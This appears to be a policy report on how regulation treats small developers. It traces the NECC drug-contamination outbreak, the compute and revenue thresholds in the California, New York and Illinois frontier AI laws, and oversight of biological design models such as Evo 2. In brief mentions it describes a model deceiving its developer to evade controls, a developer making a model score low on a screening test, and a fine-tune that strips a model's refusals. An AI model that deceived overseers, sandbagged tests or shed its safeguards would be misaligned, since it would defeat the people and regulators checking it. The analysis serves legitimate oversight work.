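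Clinic records showed which patients had received the steroid, but not the lot numbers. Kainer, Reagan and colleagues explain in *Fungal Infections Associated with Contaminated Methylprednisolone in Tennessee* that investigators estimated the lots from invoices, leftover vials and the amount used in each procedure. They found no infections among 124 patients at the clinic treated without the steroid. NECC's shipping records listed dates, volumes and lots, so officials in other states could find the clinics and then the patients. These records were essential because the patients had dispersed. People injected in Tennessee fell ill in seven states, and two were abroad.

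The recall itself saved only about a tenth of the drug, since clinics had already used the rest. Smith and colleagues estimate that the response as a whole prevented 153 cases of meningitis or stroke and 124 deaths by mid-October. Among patients diagnosed by 4 October, 28% died within 60 days, compared with 6% of those diagnosed later. The estimate of deaths applies the earlier rate to 290 later patients who survived and to the 153 prevented cases:

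0.28 × (290 + 153) ≈ 124

About 81 of the averted deaths would have been among people who already had the disease, so finding and treating patients probably saved more lives than the recall. The estimate may be too high, because searching for patients also finds milder cases that they might have survived anyway. But the death rate also fell among patients with laboratory-confirmed fungal infections, from 39% to 8%.

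### What more staff would have changed

Patients and doctors could not have complained in time, because they could not tell that a vial was dangerous. In Tennessee, half the patients had no symptoms until at least 18 days after their last injection. Some recalled vials contained visible black specks, but the fungus in them had had weeks to grow.

More inspectors could have tested the drugs, but a test of a fresh vial might have found nothing. In August 2012, a sterility test on one sample from a contaminated lot came back clean, yet FDA later found microbes in all 50 vials it tested from that lot. Between January and August 2012, NECC's own monitoring recorded 61 occasions when bacteria or mould exceeded the level at which the firm was supposed to act. A filing that honestly reported these measurements would have shown the danger even to a regulator with very few staff.

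The distance between NECC and its patients was a separate problem. Regulators in other states saw the illegal orders and complained, but they could act only against sales in their own territory. The power to close the pharmacy lay with Massachusetts, where no one fell ill. Extra inspectors in Massachusetts would not have changed that. It would have helped more if the board had published its findings in 2006, because each of the other states could then have reconsidered NECC's licence, as NECC's lawyer had expected them to do if the findings became public.

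The failure to act on warnings is the hardest to attribute to a lack of staff. Pew's *Oversight Improves After Contaminated Compounded Drugs Killed Dozens, but Risks Remain* reports that states averaged one inspector for every 230 pharmacies in 2015, and one state had one for every 900. American workplace safety agencies have about one inspector for every 7,000 workplaces. Checking a sterile drug laboratory takes longer than checking most workplaces, but inspectors visited NECC repeatedly and recommended discipline. In the deterrence formula, the chance of detection was high, but the expected penalty was close to zero.

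More staff might have shortened the delays. FDA took 26 months to send a warning letter after its 2004 inspection, and almost two more years to answer NECC's reply. Its laboratory tested the Rochester vials four days after they had expired. The Massachusetts board had no reliable system for logging complaints and assigning them to inspectors, and another clerk might have helped to fix that. But Coffey, who had read Colorado's email, did not need more staff to order an investigation.

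Staff mattered much more once people were ill. Federal grants paid for everyone on Kainer's team except Kainer. In Tennessee, 170 public health workers helped reach 1,009 exposed patients, sometimes going door to door. Kainer estimated that if the recall had come nine days later, Tennessee alone would have had 59 more cases and at least five more deaths.

### The Drug Quality and Security Act

Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013. The Act removed the advertising limits that the Supreme Court had struck down, which settled the doubt about the other conditions for ordinary compounding pharmacies. States still mainly supervise these pharmacies, which need a prescription for each patient.

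The Act also created a new kind of business, the outsourcing facility, which may make sterile drugs in bulk and sell them to hospitals without a prescription for each patient. It must follow federal manufacturing standards, list its products for FDA twice a year and report serious harm to patients. FDA inspects it on a schedule based on risk and can see its records, because the exemption for retail pharmacies does not apply. A facility with yearly sales of up to $1 million pays a third of the normal registration fee but must meet the same standards as a large one.

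Registration is voluntary. A firm that wants to supply hospitals legally has a reason to register, and hospitals can insist on a registered supplier. But a pharmacy willing to break the prescription rule can stay with its state board and avoid federal inspection until someone reports it. Cadden told FDA in 2002 that NECC filled only prescriptions for individual patients, and he could have said the same under the new Act. FDA's list had fewer than 100 registered firms in the Act's first years, and according to Pew, traditional pharmacies still do the vast majority of compounding.

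Registration has limits even for firms that accept it. NECC's owners also ran Ameridose, a larger compounder that Massachusetts licensed a month after closing its case against NECC. Ameridose was registered with FDA as a manufacturer. In 2008, inspectors found that it shipped drugs before getting sterility test results. FDA staff recommended a warning letter, but the agency never sent one, and inspectors found similar problems in 2012.

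The Act improved communication between regulators by requiring FDA to notify state boards when one of them reports action against a compounding pharmacy or concerns about it. Under that rule, Massachusetts could have learned of Colorado's order in 2011, more than a year before the outbreak. The Act also set national standards for tracking medicines through the distribution chain, as Fox News reported, but these do not cover compounded drugs. Tracing another outbreak like NECC's would again depend on the pharmacy's shipping records and the clinics' invoices. Regulators would have no such records for an AI model that anyone can copy.

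According to Pew's description of early results in FDA's report on the Act's first three years, some compounders improved their premises, recalled suspect drugs or stopped production after FDA inspections and warning letters. Inspectors also found dog beds near where staff made drugs, toaster ovens used for sterilisation and coffee filters used to filter medicines. *Congressional checkup on compounded drugs shows more to do* (Serebrov, 2018) reports that a House subcommittee was still reviewing FDA's progress in January 2018.

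These findings show that inspectors were looking for violations and that some firms responded, but they don't measure how much safer compounded drugs became, because an agency that inspects more will find more violations. Pew considers patients safer than before the Act but warns that standards still differ between states, so a patient's safety can depend on the rules of a state they have never visited.

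## Size thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the gravest harms that AI models could cause, but an AI developer as small as NECC was in 2002 would probably fall outside all three. Each law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such thresholds are another way for a regulator with few staff to save work, because it can watch a handful of companies closely and ignore the rest.

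None of the three developers in the first section's table would have any duties. The start-up used a millionth of that amount of compute, the university laboratory a ten-thousandth and the well-funded laboratory a tenth.

### Two classes of developer in California

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it,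 that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

A common approximation shows how big a model has to be. If a model uses N parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trains on D tokens, the training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so another 5 × 10^24 FLOP of either would put this model over the threshold.

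The Act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The two classes of developer have different duties:

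| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
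| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of models | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without reprisal, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The most demanding requirement is the safety framework, in which a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if a model has them, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer writes these rules itself, and the attorney general can sue it for breaking them.

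A smaller frontier developer could write its transparency report in an afternoon. The seven required items include the developer's website and the model's release date and supported languages, but no test results.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control of the model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only incident a developer has to report before any harm has occurred is a model deceiving it to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

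A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but F in the deterrence formula is zero, at least under the Act's own penalty clause. It does risk a lawsuit if it punishes an employee for speaking up, because the whistleblower provisions let covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their attorney's fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so unlike a rejected job applicant, they can see the problem and know its source. But a laboratory of 60 people may have only two covered employees, and its managers could easily guess who had complained.

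For the large developers, a penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. They may worry more about the publicity.

### How the California bill became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 set its financial threshold at $100 million, and the bill also once included independent audits. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the rewrite that produced the present Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took place on 5 September 2025.

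The Act's findings call for a law that tracks the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." They also say that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The findings do not explain why the audits were removed. Industry objected to AB 1405 that year on the grounds that audits were premature, and the same objection would have applied here.

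### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but wanted changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models without being specific enough. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical. Illinois followed a few months later with Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

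All three states use the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million, but they supervise the developers differently:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
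| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees | None | Large developers share the cost | Large developers share the cost |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In New York and Illinois, a company registers by filing a disclosure statement that lists its names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, but includes nothing about its models. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement, and the penalty for a late or false one is $1,000 a day. The offices publish lists of the companies that have filed. As with the short charity form, the regulator can use the statement to identify the companies it supervises but learns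 little more about them.

The fees matter more to an office with few staff. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must pay all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. If the office cost $3 million a year and six companies shared this equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Neither the New York nor the Illinois Act sets a number of staff, so the fees could fund a capable office or a very small one.

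New York's office can also make rules and ask for more information than the Act lists. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this power and the parts of the Act that now match California's law. The office could, for example, ask for more detail after an incident. It can recommend that the legislature lower the thresholds but cannot lower them itself. The New York Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

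### The Illinois audits

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as unique among the three laws. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements for frameworks and reports, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test whether the model is dangerous. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

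As in California's voluntary scheme, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and nobody repeats the auditor's work.

Repeating the audit would also be difficult. To protect its secrets, a developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. A second auditor would then have to ask the developer for the same documents. Within 30 days of getting the audit report, the developer must publish it with redactions and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The Act does not clearly entitle the agency or the attorney general to see the redacted parts, although its confidentiality clause provides for the possibility that they hold an unredacted copy.

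A lenient audit would therefore be hard to detect. But the published report must describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any material failure to comply, so outsiders could at least notice if one auditor reviewed far less than another.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, California's law is in force, and the first duties under the New York and Illinois laws begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers of the most advanced models operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

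Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, could still change this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as pre-empted. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

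A draft federal bill from June 2026 by two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, used the same $500 million threshold as the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it included audits every six months, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI.

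The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas make up most of the three state laws. In November Trahan proposed to pre-empt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so Illinois could keep its audits if Congress required less. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without him. Her party will control both chambers from January.

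The wording could also affect small developers. If Congress set duties only above 10^26 FLOP but stopped states from regulating any AI developer in those three areas, no state could require a smaller developer to report an incident.

A company below the compute threshold has no duties under the California, New York or Illinois law. Supporters of a single national law often say that differing state rules hurt small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this argument at a panel on 1 December. It may be true of privacy or child safety laws, but it has little force against these three because of the threshold.

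Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah on the same panel, opposed a three-year freeze because AI changes too quickly, but thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar position in November. It wanted the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern how people use AI in areas the states already regulate. A model can cause harm far from its developer's home state, as NECC's products did, so the case for a national regulator is stronger for catastrophic risks than for hiring software.

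### Three developers near the thresholds

Three invented developers show what the thresholds miss.

The first is a laboratory that has raised $4 billion from investors, spends $1.5 billion a year and has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Its revenue is $40 million. Investment does not count as revenue, so the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, and it does not need a safety framework. A parent company's revenue would count, but not the revenue of an investor that does not control the laboratory.

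The size test also depends on the previous calendar year's revenue. Suppose the laboratory starts selling its model in March 2027 and earns $800 million by December. It becomes large on 1 January 2028, and its duty under Illinois law to hire an auditor begins on 31 March. The laboratory therefore has only the lighter duties throughout 2027, the model's first year on the market, when the least is known about how people will misuse it.

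The second developer has 20 employees. It downloads an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and spends 10^22 FLOP on fine-tuning it to be a better research assistant. The fine-tuning also removes most of the model's refusals to answer dangerous questions. It used a thirty-thousandth of the original compute but may have changed the risk considerably.

Whether this company is a frontier developer depends on whether the compute used to train the original model counts. In California and New York, the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so the company is probably exempt. The Illinois definition doesn't include that requirement, so a court could count the original training. But that would make every hobbyist who adjusts a big open model a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.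 The company that trained the original model may have published a careful risk assessment, but it would describe the model before the refusals disappeared.

The third developer, with 45 employees, trains a model from scratch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Better methods and data make it about as capable as a model that took 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, then after t years it is

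C(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

After two years that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of the threshold. The rate is an assumption, but at any steady rate of improvement a fixed threshold eventually exempts models as capable as those it was written to cover. The developer could also save compute by training on a larger model's answers. The definition counts the compute used for a developer's own model but does not mention the compute used for a model that supplied its training data.

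### Why start with the largest firms

Despite these gaps, there is a good argument for thresholds. New and dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the models that cost the most to train, and few companies can afford to train such models. An office with six officials could assign one to each of six large developers.

Compute is also more practical than measures of harm because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies. Developers below the threshold spend almost nothing on compliance. For example, a university laboratory that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP can tell that it is exempt without consulting a lawyer.

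The argument supports the compute threshold better than the revenue threshold, because sales are a poor guide to what a company training a frontier model can afford. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million. A company that can pay this can also afford to write a safety framework. Even if the framework and the other extra duties cost $1 million a year, that would be less than 1% of the cost of one training run.

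The revenue threshold may still spare some developers that deserve it, such as a nonprofit that trains one large model with donated compute. But the Acts concern harms that a single user could cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon, even if the model has few other users. Revenue may instead track how many people use a model, because companies with more users tend to earn more.

### How quickly ability spreads

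Size thresholds work best if dangerous abilities stay with the companies that first develop them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the most capable models by about four months, which is shorter than the year between audits in Illinois. If a large developer finds in January that its new model gives real help with a dangerous task, and so restricts who can use it, anyone may be able to download a model of similar general ability by May.

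It is easy to read too much into the estimate. General ability is not the same as skill at a specific dangerous task, and a developer can remove some dangerous material from the training data. A company that releases a model with open weights can also be well above both thresholds. All three Acts count making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so such a company has to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases the model.

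After that, the Acts offer little. Nobody can recall a downloaded model the way NECC could recall its vials. The developer must report incidents it discovers, but it may never learn what other people have done with their copies. A four-month lag therefore gives regulators and potential victims some time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software weaknesses that a new model can find, but it does not make the later models safer.

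California's Act requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the Act's definitions. The department has to consider how soon developers can tell that the law applies to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It can only recommend changes, so a new threshold would have to go through the Legislature.

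The compute threshold will be hard to adjust. Lowering it to 10^25 FLOP would cover the third developer, but also many others whose models would be unremarkable by then. Raising it as the largest training runs grow would keep the number of covered developers small, but would exempt models that were at the frontier a year or two earlier.

### Thresholds based on spending or tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which helped shape SB 53, compares several kinds of threshold. It considers general measures of a developer's size undesirable. Among measures of cost, it prefers compute, ideally combined with other measures. It considers thresholds based on test results or a model's actual effects promising but hard to put into practice. SB 53 follows the advice to combine compute with another measure, but it uses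 revenue, which is a general measure of size.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating the company rather than each model, with a trigger such as the company's spending on AI research and development. Much of the danger may come from what a company does internally, such as using an unreleased model for its own research or guarding its weights badly, and a single model's compute doesn't measure that. The state laws already address part of this problem, because the safety framework covers internal use and security.

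With an invented line of $1 billion in yearly spending, the four approaches would treat the three developers as follows:

| Developer | Compute and revenue (full duties today) | Compute alone | Spending above $1 billion | Dangerous ability in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $4 billion from investors | No | Yes | Yes | If its model shows it |
| Company that fine-tunes an open model | No | Probably not | No | If its model shows it |
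| Efficient developer with 45 employees | No | No | No | If its model shows it |

The most obvious mistake is the exemption for a rich laboratory without customers. Either a spending threshold or dropping the revenue test would correct it. Only a test of the model itself could cover the other two developers.

But a small developer would have to pay for the test to find out whether the law applied to it. In the earlier example, having experts judge one set of answers cost about $29,000. For 500 small developers that comes to $14.5 million, most of it spent on models that pose no unusual danger. If a cheap automatic test picked out the 25 most capable models, judging those would cost $725,000. However, a developer could deliberately make its model score low on the cheap test, and assessors can reach different results with different methods. The regulator would therefore need its own testers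 or someone to check the assessors.

A regulator can test open-weight models more easily because it can download them without the developer's help. It could start with the most popular models and with fine-tuned versions advertised as no longer refusing requests. Large developers already have to define capability thresholds in their frameworks, and a regulator could use those as a first list of abilities to test for, although each company sets its own thresholds and can make them lenient.

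All three laws would also have to change their definition of a frontier model to cover specialised scientific models. The definition includes only foundation models, so it excludes these models regardless of their compute or capabilities.

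## Biological design models from small laboratories

A university group can build an AI model that designs proteins using far less compute than the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Biological design models learn from large collections of natural proteins or DNA. Some predict things such as the shape a protein folds into, or whether a change in a gene is likely to cause disease. Others propose new designs. For example, a researcher looking for a cancer drug can specify a spot on a tumour cell, and the model suggests proteins that might attach to it. A laboratory then has to make the proteins and test whether any work.

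Some of these models might also help a skilled person make a virus or toxin more dangerous. The harm could reach people on another continent. The model's role would be hard to detect, because doctors could identify the disease without learning that a model had helped design it.

Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented AI models in biology, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of models released since September 2024. Companies are more prominent among the best-known models, and drug firms may also have unpublished ones. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset of the models, and its estimates range from about 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP.

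A lower compute threshold would not help much. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit biological design models more than compute does, so a small model trained on the right data could be more worrying than a big one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

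### Evo 2 and the data its makers left out

Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and the chipmaker NVIDIA built it with researchers from Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. They released it in February 2025, and *Nature* has since published the paper on it, according to *Evo 2 Trained on 128,000 Genomes Can Now Design Bacterial-Scale DNA*.

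The model learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, and can process a million letters at once. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90% accurate at telling harmless variants from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). It can also write new sequences up to the length of a simple bacterium's genome.

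Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give the larger version's size as 40 billion parameters and its training data as 9.3 trillion letters. The approximation used earlier for language models puts its training compute at

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was just over a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a forty-fifth of the threshold in the three states. Training still occupied more than 2,000 chips for several months. Renting 2,000 chips for three months at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $8.6 million. Most university groups work on a far smaller scale.

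The developers published the trained parameters, the code and the training data, so anyone can run or modify the model. They argue that openness lets other researchers examine their work, reproduce it and build on it.

Before training the model, Brixi and colleagues removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model was poor at predicting sequences from the excluded viruses, and its output was close to random when they tried to make it produce proteins from viruses that infect people. They caution that others might weaken this protection by modifying the model, so the results for the version that Arc released may not hold for modified versions.

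### Two surveys of biological models

Few developers report any safeguards. Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers and got roughly 34,000 results. It used language models to discard papers that did not describe a new model in biology, and to extract details such as training data and safeguards from the rest. People reviewed the 72 most notable models and every entry that reported a safeguard.

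The final database contains 1,196 models, and 3.2% of them, or about 38, have a documented safeguard. More than half of those 38 are leading general-purpose language models, which Epoch AI included because they can also answer questions about biology. Safeguards are documented for 95% of these language models, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or about 17. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented pre-release risk assessment.

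The count of safeguards may be somewhat low, because for most models nobody checked for safeguards that the software had missed. Many of the models may also not need safeguards. A program that classifies mutations in one human gene as harmful or harmless, for example, has little obvious use as a weapon. The survey shows that precautions are rare in the field, but not how many dangerous models lack them.

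*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the models that matter most. They found 1,131 tools: 890 in the literature, 196 through experts and 45 in a targeted search. From the 367 that might be at the frontier of their field, they chose 57 to represent different tasks and designs, and scored each for maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse.

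RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* placed 13 of the 57 tools in a "Red" group, the one of highest concern, and 15 in an "Amber" group for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the tools in the Red group (at least eight of the 13) are open source. Availability was part of the assessment, so openness may have pushed some tools into that group. The 57 were also deliberately selected as advanced tools, so the Red share of 23% can't be generalized to the other thousand.

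Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, so a list like this soon goes out of date. RAND is now building an observatory that will keep assessing new tools, publishing summaries and giving details to trusted government users. The pace of change may be less dramatic than the number of new tools suggests. In its Spring 2026 review of the field, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress as steady and incremental.

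### When no developer is small enough

Bradford's formula from the first section compares the benefit of regulating a firm, b × s, with the cost, K + v × s, so it exempts any laboratory with no revenue. To count harm that has no connection with sales, the formula needs a benefit a that does not depend on size. A firm is then exempt only if

a + b × s < K + v × s

Suppose a developer's model could contribute to a catastrophe costing 200 billion euros, and safety duties cut the yearly chance of this by one in a million. Then a is 200,000 euros a year. If K is 100,000 euros, the benefit exceeds the cost even at zero revenue, and it continues to do so for larger firms as long as b exceeds v, so no firm should be exempt because it is small.

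The objection is that nobody knows the chance. With the earlier values of b = 0.05 and v = 0.01, the exemption depends heavily on what one assumes:

| Assumed cut in the yearly chance | a, in euros | Exempt below revenue of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 200,000 | No exemption |
| 1 in 5 million | 40,000 | 1.5 million euros |
| 1 in 10 million | 20,000 | 2 million euros |
| 1 in 100 million | 2,000 | 2.45 million euros |

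Experience isn't enough to tell which row is right. Even if 1,000 models went ten years without a catastrophe, a standard rule of thumb would only put the yearly chance per model below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times one in a million. Using the formula also means estimating what share of the risk a safety duty would remove, which is harder than estimating the risk itself.

Even someone who accepts the first row would not want to regulate every biological model. Applying a 100,000-euro duty to all 1,131 tools would cost about 113 million euros a year. If only the 13 tools in the highest group carried the assumed risk, the benefit would be 2.6 million euros, and regulating those 13 alone would cost 1.3 million. The argument against a size exemption therefore supports sorting models by what they can do, which would also need funding.

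The value of a duty also falls if there are substitutes. When a person who cannot get one tool can download another that does the same thing, duties on the first tool's developer hardly change the chance of harm. This is a strong argument against new duties for models that only match what is already openly available, but it doesn't apply to the first model with a new ability.

### Evidence that the risk is low

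Frosst, Hooker and their co-authors (2024) reviewed research on AI and biological risk and found it immature and often speculative. They thought, on the available evidence, that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* noted in April 2025 that nobody had made any of Evo 2's generated genomes in a laboratory and tested them in living cells. The Decoder's *Evo 2 an AI model that understands the language of life* reported that Brian Hie, one of the model's makers, acknowledged that the genomes would probably not work yet.

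Sceptics can no longer argue that generated genomes exist only on a computer. Zakaria describes a later experiment in which researchers used AI models to design whole genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, then made them, and the viruses infected and killed bacteria. The experiment did not involve viruses that infect people, and is little evidence of whether a model could design one.

The largest experiment on laboratory skills tested chatbots. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic,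 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the rest of the internet.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that chatbot users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbot users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

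The chatbots of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little, and very large effects look unlikely. The trial did not test biological design models, so it cannot establish how much they help. It measured whether beginners could carry out known procedures, whereas a design model would mainly help people who already have laboratory skills to make something new. A comparable trial would give trained biologists a harmless design problem, with and without the model.

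The two kinds of system are also starting to work together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers how AI agents may reduce the expertise needed to use a specialised biological tool. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expects people to put their biology questions to an agent, which will use several narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. If he is right, trials of chatbots alone will become less informative.

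### What a form, a complaint or a test could reveal

A short filing would take a laboratory little effort and give the regulator a list of models. Epoch AI had to sift through 34,000 search results to compile such a list. The regulator could ask what the model does, what data went into it, and whether anyone assessed its risks before release. It should also ask which earlier model the developer started from. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is a modified version of another, and 58 build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. If the regulator learned of a problem in one model, it could then look for the models built from it.

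Outsiders could check some of the answers. Evo 2's developers published its training data, so another biologist can confirm that the viruses are missing. Researchers did a similar check when they compared charities' declarations with their articles of incorporation. Only 46% of the models in the database have public training data, so the rest are harder to check.

The most important answer would describe what the model could do if misused, and publishing that could be dangerous. Epoch AI removed details about safeguards from its public database and shares them only with people who have a legitimate interest. The regulator would have to keep such answers confidential, and would lose the free checking by outsiders that public records allow. RAND plans a calculator that developers can use to rate the risk of their own models and find voluntary safeguards, but it will not serve as a safety certificate.

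Complaints would have to come mostly from other scientists. People who use a protein model for their research have little reason to object to it. Victims of an epidemic would complain too late and would not know which model, if any, was involved. A peer reviewer or a biosecurity researcher might recognise a dangerous ability, but often only after the laboratory has published the paper and the model.

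Something like this happened with Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. After its publication, outside experts warned that open biological models could lead to accidents or misuse. Arc could not change the copies people already had, but its researchers worked with those experts on the choice of data and the safety tests for Evo 2 before releasing it. Complaints about one model can thus improve the next. To allow complaints to improve the model they are about, a law could require developers to tell the regulator and a few independent experts about a release some weeks ahead.

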